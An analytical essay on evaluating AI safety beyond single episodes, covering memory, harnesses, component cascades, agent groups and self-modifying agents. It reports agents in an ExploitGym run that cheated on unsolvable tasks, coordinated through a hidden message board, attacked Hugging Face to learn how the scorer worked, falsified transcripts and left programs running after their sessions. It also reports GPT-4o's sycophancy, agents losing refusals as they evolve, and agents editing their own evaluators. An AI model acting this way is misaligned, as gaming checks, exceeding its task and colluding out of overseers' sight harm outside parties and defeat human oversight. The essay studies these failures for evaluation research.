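This approach makes the episode long enough to include the cause of an error. If an agent uses an address that the user deleted ten turns earlier, the deletion is in the same record, so evaluators can see both when they score the episode. But the scripts are much shorter than months of use, and they supply the memory entries, so they don't test what an agent would choose to save.

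The results are a good argument against averaging scores across different risks. The smallest of the five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, followed the rule in all 24 episodes about forgetting rules but passed only 1 of the 24 about leaks. Its 23 failures weren't necessarily leaks, because the default scoring counts a refusal as a failure even where refusing is the safe choice. Phi-3.5-mini passed 21 of the episodes about forgetting rules and 10 of those about leaks. All five models are small enough to run on a home computer, and none of the differences between them on a single risk remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

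### Scoring a memory or a curve

If memory changes behaviour, evaluators could include it in what they score. They could score a particular memory state, such as everything one clinic's assistant has stored up to 1 November, or report the whole exposure curve. Al-Tawaha and colleagues favour the curve because they think the safety of memory develops over time and a single snapshot can't capture it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece without new data, also calls for safety assessments that cover many sessions and changes to memory.

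A score for a memory state better predicts what one clinic's assistant will do tomorrow, but it starts to go out of date with the next session. A curve is more useful to a supplier choosing between memory designs because it shows how quickly the risk grows under each design.

The main difficulty with both is that users' memories differ. An exposure curve counts interactions, but the shuffling tests suggest that their content matters most. After 1,000 interactions, a dental practice may have stored mostly reminders about check-ups, and a psychiatric clinic may have stored family histories. An average curve can hide such differences, as an overall violation rate can, so the supplier should also report how much the clinics' curves differ.

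Testing every clinic's memory wouldn't take very many runs. For 50 clinics and 40 probes, the supplier needs 2,000 runs with memory. Since the clinics all use the same model and configuration, they can share the 40 runs without memory, for a total of 2,040 at each checkpoint. The supplier could run the probes inside each clinic's own system and collect only the counts, so that patients' notes never leave the clinic.

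Choosing the probes is harder. A question from Patient B about diabetes medication is dangerous only where the memory contains another diabetic patient. If every clinic gets the same probes, evaluators can compare the results but will miss dangers specific to one clinic. If each clinic gets probes based on its own notes, evaluators will find more of those dangers, but a high rate at one clinic may just mean that its probes were harder. A reasonable compromise is to write templates, such as a question about whichever condition is most common in the clinic's notes, and fill them in by a fixed rule.

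Another approach is to check each user's memory while the assistant is working. The kind of violation Al-Tawaha and colleagues study requires the system to retrieve something unsafe, so a program can inspect the retrieved text before the model replies. Their monitor caught about 97% of violations on the medical stream and 98% on the registrar stream. However, its reported scores imply that very roughly half of its alarms were false, and it was trained using the same judge that the human reviewers often disagreed with. A false alarm may still do little harm if the assistant can answer without its memory.

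A supplier that tries only to lower the exposure curve will be tempted to make the assistant forget. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that passes on only memories closely related to the question. At its strictest setting, the average rate at which irrelevant memories distorted answers fell from 50% to 0%, but the rate at which the assistants failed to use helpful memories properly rose from 20% to 97%. An exposure curve for safety therefore needs a second curve showing how much useful information the assistant still recalls.

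Neither curve measures what the user carries from one session to the next. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek advice every day for five days from language models, only some of which remembered earlier conversations. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. A probe sent to the assistant after 1,000 sessions has the same wording as one sent on the first day, but by then a real receptionist may be asking different questions and checking fewer of the answers.

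## Tools, harnesses and groups of agents

Tools make it harder to decide what to score because they affect things outside the system, whereas memory affects the system's own later sessions. When an assistant moves an appointment, the harness, the calendar program and the clinic's permissions all help determine what happens, so the acting system includes more than the model. The effects can also continue after the transcript ends. A file stays changed, another agent reads a message the next day, or a scheduled job runs later.

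### The reminder that kept running

On Monday, a receptionist asks the clinic's AI assistant to remind 12 patients to fast before their procedures on Wednesday. The assistant schedules a text message for 6 p.m. on Tuesday: "Please don't eat anything after midnight tonight." But it mistakenly sets the message to repeat every day. The patients get it again on Wednesday evening, and on Thursday morning one of them, who has diabetes, skips breakfast and faints.

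| Scoring stops | What the evaluator finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, when the session ends | The assistant scheduled the right message for the right patients | Pass |
| Tuesday at 7 p.m. | All 12 patients received the message on time | Pass |
| Thursday at noon | All 12 received it again, and one fainted | Fail |

The transcript is the same in every row. The evaluator who stops on Tuesday even follows good practice by checking the real outcome instead of trusting the assistant's report.

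Stopping later isn't always better, though, because the verdict depends more on what other people do the longer evaluators wait. If the receptionist notices the repeat setting on Wednesday afternoon and deletes the job, the Thursday verdict is a pass, even though the assistant made the same mistake.

Evaluators can avoid some of this by scoring what a session leaves behind. At the end of Monday's session, they can find the repeat setting by listing the changed files, unread messages, new permissions and scheduled jobs. In a simulated clinic, they can also move the clock forward to Thursday and see what happens if nobody steps in. They may still miss an effect in a place they didn't check, so they should report when they stopped observing and what was still running.

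### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. Its results show how much the harness can change a score. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
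| What carries over between requests | Notes the model chooses to keep | The model's reasoning state, with long conversations condensed |
| Astra's score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the test | about $26,000 | about $19,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none". That is 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI found with Sol in July. Sol solved all six levels of one game with OpenAI's harness, while no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

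Widely shared reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had published the comparison itself, points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the difference falls from 92 points to 55. The other 37 points come from changing Astra's harness.

The right figures for comparing the two models are therefore 62.7% and 7.8%, while the right one for judging how much Astra can do is 99.9%, its result in the better setup. These results all measure capability, so they don't show whether either harness makes Astra more likely to cause harm.

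### Chat page, API and web search

The August 2026 audit *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* gives some evidence on outputs that matter for safety. Its researchers put 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant: 198 from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. They used both ChatGPT's chat page and the API, the interface that other programs use. Through each, they asked every question three times with web search and three times without, collecting 4,812 responses in total.

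| Share of correct answers | API | Chat page |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, with search | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, with search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

An evaluator who tested only the API without search would report 88.5% on SafetyBench, but the chat page with search scores 84.4%. Search also reversed whether the API or the chat page scored higher on that benchmark, so the evaluator couldn't estimate the chat page's score by subtracting a fixed amount from the API's.

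Some of the variation is chance. On SafetyBench without search, two API answers to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time, and two chat answers 8.2%. An API answer and a chat answer disagreed 10.3% of the time. The access method therefore mattered, but asking again through the same method also produced much of the disagreement.

The two routes differed far more in their sources than in their answers. With search on, they shared only about 4% of their cited web pages. A benchmark that scores only the chosen option would miss this difference, which matters because a patient may follow a link to bad medical advice even when the answer is correct.

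The audit has much less evidence on refusals. The model declined to answer only six times, on four questions, and usually in just one of three runs. The researchers argue that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. They are right about guardrails, but six refusals of multiple-choice questions about bias are weak evidence of how often a dangerous request would get through.

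The audit also compares whole products, so it can't show whether the system prompt, the moderation or something else on the chat page caused the differences. Like Gringras's study of scaffolds, it supports testing the configuration people will use but doesn't show that the configuration matters equally for every kind of harm.

### Failures that pass between components

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that a product can fail even when an evaluator tests each component separately and finds nothing wrong, because each component changes what the next one receives. They call this process a *cascade*.

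In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate AI service classifies the combined text as a crisis. A language model then receives a crisis plan and responds accordingly, and the company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress. The database found relevant messages, and the language model followed its plan. The classification looks like the weak point, but it depended on the messages the database supplied.

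The clinic's assistant could have a similar fault. Suppose the model uses a lookup service to check whether a patient has restricted who may receive information. By design, the service returns a blank when it is overloaded, which happens in 2% of calls. The model follows every restriction the service reports, but it treats a blank as permission. If 5% of calls concern patients with a restriction, and blanks are unrelated to restrictions, the assistant leaks information in 0.1% of calls (0.02 × 0.05), or about 5 of 5,000 sessions. A test of the lookup service would find no wrong answers, and a test of the model would miss the fault unless it included blanks.

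Testing the finished product would reveal the leaks, given enough sessions, and that may be all a clinic's manager needs before approving the assistant. But Neumann and Singh point out that such a test doesn't explain the leaks. Whoever repairs the fault must trace it through components that different companies may control. The supplier can't see inside the lookup service, and the company running that service can't see how the model reads a blank. Publishing the model's weights wouldn't help much, because the fault isn't in the weights alone.

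Their paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how common cascades are. It explains why a system isn't shown to be safe just because each component passes its own tests. Someone also has to test the components together and record what they send each other.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

A system's components can also be other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent had its own task, and the company intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

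Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They shared discoveries, assigned one another tasks and built common tools. Much of this work was meant to fool the scoring program, which the agents believed would read their transcripts and reject solutions obtained by cheating.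 OpenAI's setup included no such check.

About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. They got into parts of its production systems and took private code and data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another avoided some of the more damaging steps but kept attacking. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

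The evidence has some weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they relied heavily on agents running Sol to read them. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't always notice quickly, and Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. The test agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small trials, but a transcript is much weaker evidence if the agent can edit it.

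Some agents also left behind programs that sent information to the board after their runs had ended. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model in a separate evaluation found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. An evaluator who read only the later transcripts would see the break-in but not which agents had left the material that made it so easy. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, so their account also stops before this break-in.

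### Three ways to score the attack

Here is what three kinds of safety score would have recorded about the attack on Hugging Face.

| Score attached to | What it would have recorded | What it would have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Each episode | About 700 runs in which an agent joined an attack | That the runs contributed to one attack |
| Each model | Attackers running mostly on one research model, with about 5% on Sol | How much each agent's choice depended on the others |
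| The group | One group that attacked an outside company | Which agents refused, and how often a similar group would attack |

Episode scores would have been least informative about agents that helped the group without attacking anyone. Some agents gave up their chance of completing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A reviewer who read only one of those transcripts might see just an agent that had broken its own test.

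The usual ExploitGym score would have been even worse, since it records only whether an agent solved its task. An agent that failed its task after helping to break into a company would score zero, the same as one that failed and did nothing else.

A score for each model should include how many of its agents had the opportunity to attack. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 2.3% of them, so the failure seems rare. But nearly all the agents already on the board joined the attack.

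The investigators received 1,196 transcripts from a search for agents using the board. Sol accounts for 122 of these, or about 10%, but only about 5% of the attackers. A Sol agent on the board may therefore have been about half as likely to attack as one running the research model. But these figures are approximate, and the two models' agents may have had different tasks, budgets and starting times.

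A group score describes the event best, but it has a sample size of one. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way in, so their decisions were far from independent. If the correlation between the decisions of any two of the 533 agents were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as two independent agents (533 / (1 + 532 × 0.5)).

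### The model's disposition or the group's conduct

People who want to score the model have a good reply to the objection that a group was responsible. About 95% of the attackers ran the same weights, so an obvious explanation for their similar choices is a shared disposition.

The training history supports this reply. Training aimed to make the research model persistent and able to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found rare cases in which agents set up unauthorised ways to communicate and training then reinforced this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases became much more common.

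OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July and restarted its evaluations the next day. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board and were exchanging messages again. This suggests that the behaviour didn't depend on old messages. It doesn't prove that the cause was in the weights, because the difficult tasks and the shared service also remained.

Supporters of scoring interactions can reply that the same weights behaved very differently in different circumstances, which a description of the weights wouldn't show. Agents were more likely to use the board if they had harder tasks or more room to reason. Once there, they did things together that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent couldn't have done alone. Some agents pressed reluctant ones to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. One particularly active agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly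 chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to compromise systems outside its task can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with its production harness and system prompt. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own test, which changed the harness and prompt together. It also concerns the software around the model rather than exchanges between agents. Still, with a difference that large, a score for the bare model would poorly predict the product's behavior.

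Both replies seem partly right. A tendency to follow one's peers into an attack is a disposition of the model, even if it never shows when the model works alone. But evaluators have to test the model among peers to find it, and what the peers do will affect the result. OpenAI's response addressed both the group and the model. It disabled the parts of the shared service that agents had used for messages, and it locked away the research model's weights.

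The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether model instances colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The July records can help answer both questions, but investigators can't tell from them how much each factor contributed, because nobody varied one while holding the other constant.

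### How to separate them

An experiment could do that by testing two models, A and B, each with and without live peers. The tests would run in a sealed simulation with fake targets. Every agent would have the same task mix, tools and reasoning budget.

Every agent, including those working alone, would also need the same opportunity to attack. Otherwise, a lone agent might behave well only because it did not know of a way to attack, and the experiment would not distinguish willingness from capability.

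These made-up results show how evaluators could interpret the share of agents that attack.

| Main cause | A alone | A with peers | B alone | B with peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 60% | 65% | 2% | 4% |
| The exchange between agents | 2% | 80% | 2% | 75% |
| The two in combination | 2% | 80% | 2% | 4% |

In the top row, testing single agents is enough to identify the dangerous model. In the middle row, changing the model barely helps, so the developer should concentrate on how agents communicate. The bottom row would partly support both sides, since A is more dangerous than B but single-agent tests would give them the same score.

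Two additional tests would show more about how the attack spreads. Evaluators could place one A agent in a group of B agents to see whether it starts an attack and whether the others follow. They could also show a lone agent a recorded message board from just before an attack. If lone agents join as often as agents with live peers do, evaluators could measure the tendency to follow without running a whole group. However, live peers can answer an agent's doubts or press it to keep a promise, and a recording can't reproduce that.

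Evaluators could count each agent working alone as a separate observation, but where agents have peers, they would have to count groups. With 20 groups of 50 agents for each model, the two conditions with peers would need 2,000 runs but provide only 40 independent observations. If none of one model's 20 groups attacked, the true attack rate for such groups could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Agents might also recognise the simulation, and then their restraint or aggression would be a poor guide to their behaviour outside it.

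Outside researchers can't run the experiment on the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation, modelled on the incident, of how Astra, a different model, behaves when a task is difficult. A good result would give some reassurance about how a single agent behaves under pressure. To forecast what 1,200 copies of Astra would do with a message board, OpenAI would have to test copies in groups.

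## Updated weights and agents that change themselves

A safety score describes the system that evaluators tested, but that system may soon change. A developer can release a new model version under the same product name, a customer can fine-tune the weights, and some agents rewrite their own notes, tools or even weights as they work. The old score may still be a good guide to the changed system, but someone has to test whether it is.

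### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. Each update changed the model's weights but kept its name. The update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

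Before launching this version, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, hands-on sessions with experts, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

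None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which a flattering model can score well on. The update had also added those ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on OpenAI's forum, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how interactions evolve.

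OpenAI retested the finished update rather than reusing an old score, but its tests didn't cover the trait that had changed. Developers could partly guard against this by giving the old and new versions the same few thousand prompts and reading the replies that differ most. That can reveal a change nobody thought to measure, though not one that appears only after weeks of use.

Two days after the rollout, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and to announce even subtle updates.

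### Fine-tuning on a few bad examples

Fine-tuning a model only on insecure code can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when only 1% to 5% of the training examples were misaligned, such as wrong medical answers, and the rest were clean. The models became substantially more dishonest, including on unrelated subjects, though smaller proportions of bad examples had less effect.

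If a clinic's supplier fine-tunes its assistant on 10,000 old conversations, 1% is 100 conversations. Liu and colleagues used deliberately flawed examples in a controlled setup, so their results don't show that 100 ordinary mistakes would have the same effect. But fine-tuning can cause problems even when the data look harmless. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which benign fine-tuning weakened models' safety training, and other work in which training a model to be more helpful made it worse at protecting privacy.

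The original model's score is therefore a starting estimate for the fine-tuned one. The supplier should repeat the safety tests as well as checking whether the assistant has got better at booking appointments.

### When each episode makes the next agent

Fine-tuning usually happens at a known time, so evaluators can test before and after it. An agent that updates itself may change after every task. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe this with an *update function*, f:

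state(i+1) = f(state(i), trajectory(i), feedback(i))

A function f updates the agent's state, which consists of its weights, memory, tools and *workflow* (the steps in which it calls a model and combines the answers). After each task, f takes the current state, a record of what happened and some feedback, such as a user's rating or the agent's own criticism, and returns the state that will attempt the next task. In the simple case of ordinary memory growth, f only adds notes. Developers usually design f to improve performance over many tasks, so it includes no safety protections unless they add them.

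Each episode is evidence about the current agent and also changes it. Suppose a new agent violates a safety rule in 1% of episodes, and each episode raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points. Over the first 100 episodes the average rate is about 6%, but the agent that starts the next episode has a rate of 11%. The average accurately summarizes those episodes but underestimates the risk in the next one.

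Evaluators can freeze the whole agent before testing it, just as they can freeze a memory. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*. Their benchmark gives agents five opportunities to update themselves and tests a frozen copy before the first update and after each one. They say they are evaluating the evolving process rather than the final agent.

### Four ways to misevolve

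Shao and colleagues use the term *misevolution* for when an agent changes itself in ways that lead to unintended harm. They looked for it in weights, memory, tools and workflows. Three of their experiments used the same set of 160 requests for malicious code, which a safe agent should refuse.

| What changed | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on tasks it invented | 31.3% | 0.6% |
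| Memory: a coding agent saved strategies from earlier work | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow: a program searched for better ways to organise the agent's steps | 36.3% | 5.6% |

**Weights.** The first row comes from Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Shao and colleagues tested four models before and after this training, and all four became less safe on every test reported. On a broader set of harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points, much less than the fall in the table. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually.

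Another agent, which trained itself to use a computer, completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases after training, up from 39.5% before. Extra safety training can repair some of such damage. For one Absolute Zero model, it raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

**Memory.** The coding agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and worked through 50 ordinary software problems in three rounds, saving strategies as it went. With these strategies in its context, it refused 87 of the 160 malicious requests, down from 159. Successful attacks rose from 1 (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%), so many of the requests it stopped refusing still did not succeed as attacks. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 107 (66.9%).

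Memory can also change an agent's behavior suddenly. A simulated customer service agent behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had dropped sharply because it had learned that refunds earn good ratings.

Agents created a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could then reuse it on a similar task where carelessness was dangerous. The second task was tested in 25 cases, and across eight models an average of 65.5% of them went wrong. The agents also failed to notice malicious code that the researchers had hidden in popular software projects. Even the best model refused to turn such a project into a tool only 7.28% of the time.

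The program ended up with a seemingly harmless workflow that generates three answers and combines them into one. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which may be the most dangerous one when the request is malicious.

### How artificial were the tests?

According to the study's appendix, the coding agent's system prompt only called it a helpful coding assistant before it acquired its memories. Afterwards, the prompt also told it to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. That instruction could explain some of the fall from 99.4% to 54.4%. A fairer comparison would have given both agents the same instruction and left the memories blank for one of them.

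In the main tests of customer-facing agents, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. Each agent saw three successes and three failures, along with each action's success rate. The customer service agent's prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The appendix includes instructions for a simulated customer who gives high scores only to a salesperson who lies about a drone. These tests show that an agent can learn bad habits from bad incentives, but not how often real customers provide such incentives.

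The prompt made the hidden-code test harder by telling agents to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference. When the researchers asked agents to check safety as well, refusals rose to about 69% for two models. The tool-reuse test had no comparison with agents that wrote fresh code each time, so some of the 65.5% may be ordinary insecure programming that has little to do with self-change.

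Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only. With these memories, GPT-4o's attack success rate on a browser safety test rose from 37% to 51%. The rate was 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, so the content of the memories mattered, not just the longer prompt. In the failures they examined by hand, most of the memories involved were about how to get things done, which seems to have made the agents more inclined to act. Memories of refusing harmful tasks helped, but they also made agents refuse harmless ones.

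Liu and colleagues repeated the handwritten-memory tests on 11 newer models. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 40% to 100% in sales and from 0% to 100% in customer service, but it stayed at 0% in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four settings. The exact percentages are imprecise because the tests had only 40 cases across the four settings, but a contrast this large suggests that the weights strongly affect whether an agent learns the wrong lesson.

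### SEABench and its missing failures

SEABench, which Das and colleagues released in September 2026, compares agents that change themselves with otherwise identical agents that don't. The agents work as personal assistants in a simulated workspace with emails, calendars, and health and financial records. They can't change their weights, but depending on the test they can edit their standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. An agent works through five ordinary tasks that encourage it to become more efficient or thorough. The researchers then stop it from changing itself and give it five safety tests, each of which it can complete without causing harm.

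The self-changing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests. The unchanged agents failed none, largely because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agent passed and the self-changing agent failed.

The results across all the test versions the search produced are more informative. Self-changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and unchanged agents failed 833, or 24%. In 514 pairs only the self-changing agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanged one did. Self-change therefore seems to have made failures about a third more common. Even this isn't an estimate for everyday use, because all the versions came from a search for problems.

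On the 720 selected tests, the agents that had changed also completed more tasks (47.2%) than the unchanged agents (35.7%). A supplier may well accept some extra risk for that improvement, but not the risk of sending a patient's records to the wrong person.

Agents that could edit their tools failed most often, in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for those that edited instructions and 37.1% for those that edited memory procedures. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only if asked to, when it should have done so by default. A fault like this is hard to spot in the agent's reasoning, which may look harmless even when the tool causes harm. A program that monitored reasoning prevented about 90% of harmful outputs from agents that had changed their instructions, but only 54.8% from those that had changed their tools.

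Das and colleagues trace failures to self-change as a whole. To attribute a failure to one note or tool, they would need to compare the agent with a copy that lacks only that item, which they leave to future work. They also used Kimi K2.5, one of the three models tested, to judge the results.

### Scoring the process that makes the model

If the agent changes after every task, perhaps evaluators should score the update function, which can stay the same. Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, made a similar proposal about training in a talk called *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*. He suggests evaluating the program that produces a model instead of the weights that come out of it:

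1. Build many simulated environments, each with its own training data and simulated people.
2. Run the whole training process separately in each one.
3. Let the resulting model act there, and see what happens in the long run.
4. Use a test written for that environment to decide whether the outcome counts as a failure.

The score is then the share of runs that fail. Simulations can continue past the point where a real-world test would have to stop, so evaluators can even check whether the AI took control or killed everyone.

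The obvious problem is cost, as Kalai accepts. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs with no failures would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a frontier model, that could mean 300 full training runs. The idea is much more practical for an agent that edits only its notes and tools. Without training any weights, a supplier could run 300 copies of the clinic assistant through a simulated year each and test the resulting agents.

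Realism is a harder problem. The guarantee covers only new environments drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it applies to the real world only if the real world could plausibly have been one of the draws. Kalai argues that a broad range of imperfect simulations is safer than one elaborate simulation that may be wrong. That seems right, but 300 environments can share a mistake, such as having no patients who lie about who they are, and running more simulations with the same mistake won't help. Kalai also says there is no paper on the proposal yet, so nobody has shown how well it works.

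A good average can also hide one terrible outcome. If 999 runs each save a clinic £10,000 and the thousandth causes £5 million of harm, the average is still a gain of nearly £5,000 per run. Kalai's method avoids this because it counts failures without offsetting them against successes, but a low failure rate can still hide how severe the failures are.

Evaluators should therefore report the worst outcomes separately. Lin and colleagues do this when they measure how much of an earlier trading skill an agent loses after learning unrelated things. An agent using one method, SkillOpt, lost 0.53 points more on average than an agent that never updated, and 5.2 points more when comparing the worst 10% of each one's outcomes. Agents using the other eight methods lost less than the agent that never updated, both on average and in the worst cases. The benchmark doesn't measure harm, but the same calculation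 would work for safety scores.

A score for the process also can't show that a particular agent is safe. Evaluators learn more by combining it with a test of the finished agent than by using either alone. For example, if 1% of runs produce a dangerous agent, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones without rejecting any safe ones, an agent that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

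### What should trigger a new test?

Developers' frameworks have mostly tied new evaluations to gains in capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers new frontier models and incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. It also covers major deployment changes, such as releasing the weights, if they mean earlier reports no longer apply. An October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

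Rules like these make sense for dangerous capabilities, but they would probably have missed the GPT-4o update, which made the model more sycophantic without making it much more capable.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a general-purpose model that its original developer keeps training is still the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue. If another company modifies the model, that company becomes a provider with its own legal duties when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

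This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing power used to modify a model, not how much the model's behaviour changes. Training could remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing power. The guidelines use the threshold to determine who has legal duties, so staying below it is not evidence that the old safety score still holds.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned for and documented in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. An assistant that sorts emergency patients could therefore keep adjusting within limits set in advance without a new assessment. This is close to approving the system's update process in advance, which works only if the provider can predict what changes that process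 will produce.

An agent that changes itself needs more specific triggers. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change, testing each one before it takes effect, and requiring a person to review any attempt to alter the agent's basic goals or safety rules. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence that an update worked on one task from permission to reuse it everywhere. A tool that works well for sharing a clinic's opening hours still needs a new test before it shares patients' medical results.

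If 50 clinics each hold 100 sessions, the supplier needs 200,000 runs to apply 40 safety probes after every session. Testing every 25 sessions takes 8,000, but an agent can go wrong between tests, as the one that learned to give refunds did. A sensible compromise is to test at regular intervals and also whenever the agent changes a tool, a permission or a standing instruction.

An agent must not be able to edit the test used to evaluate it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that if agents can change their own evaluators, a better score may only mean an easier test. It suggests having the old and new evaluators judge the same frozen agents, then comparing both sets of verdicts with a protected reference. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), it is still an open question whether an agent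 could stay safe through many updates without any human input.

If a test fails, the supplier can restore the last state that passed, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This undoes the changes to the agent but not the messages it has already sent.
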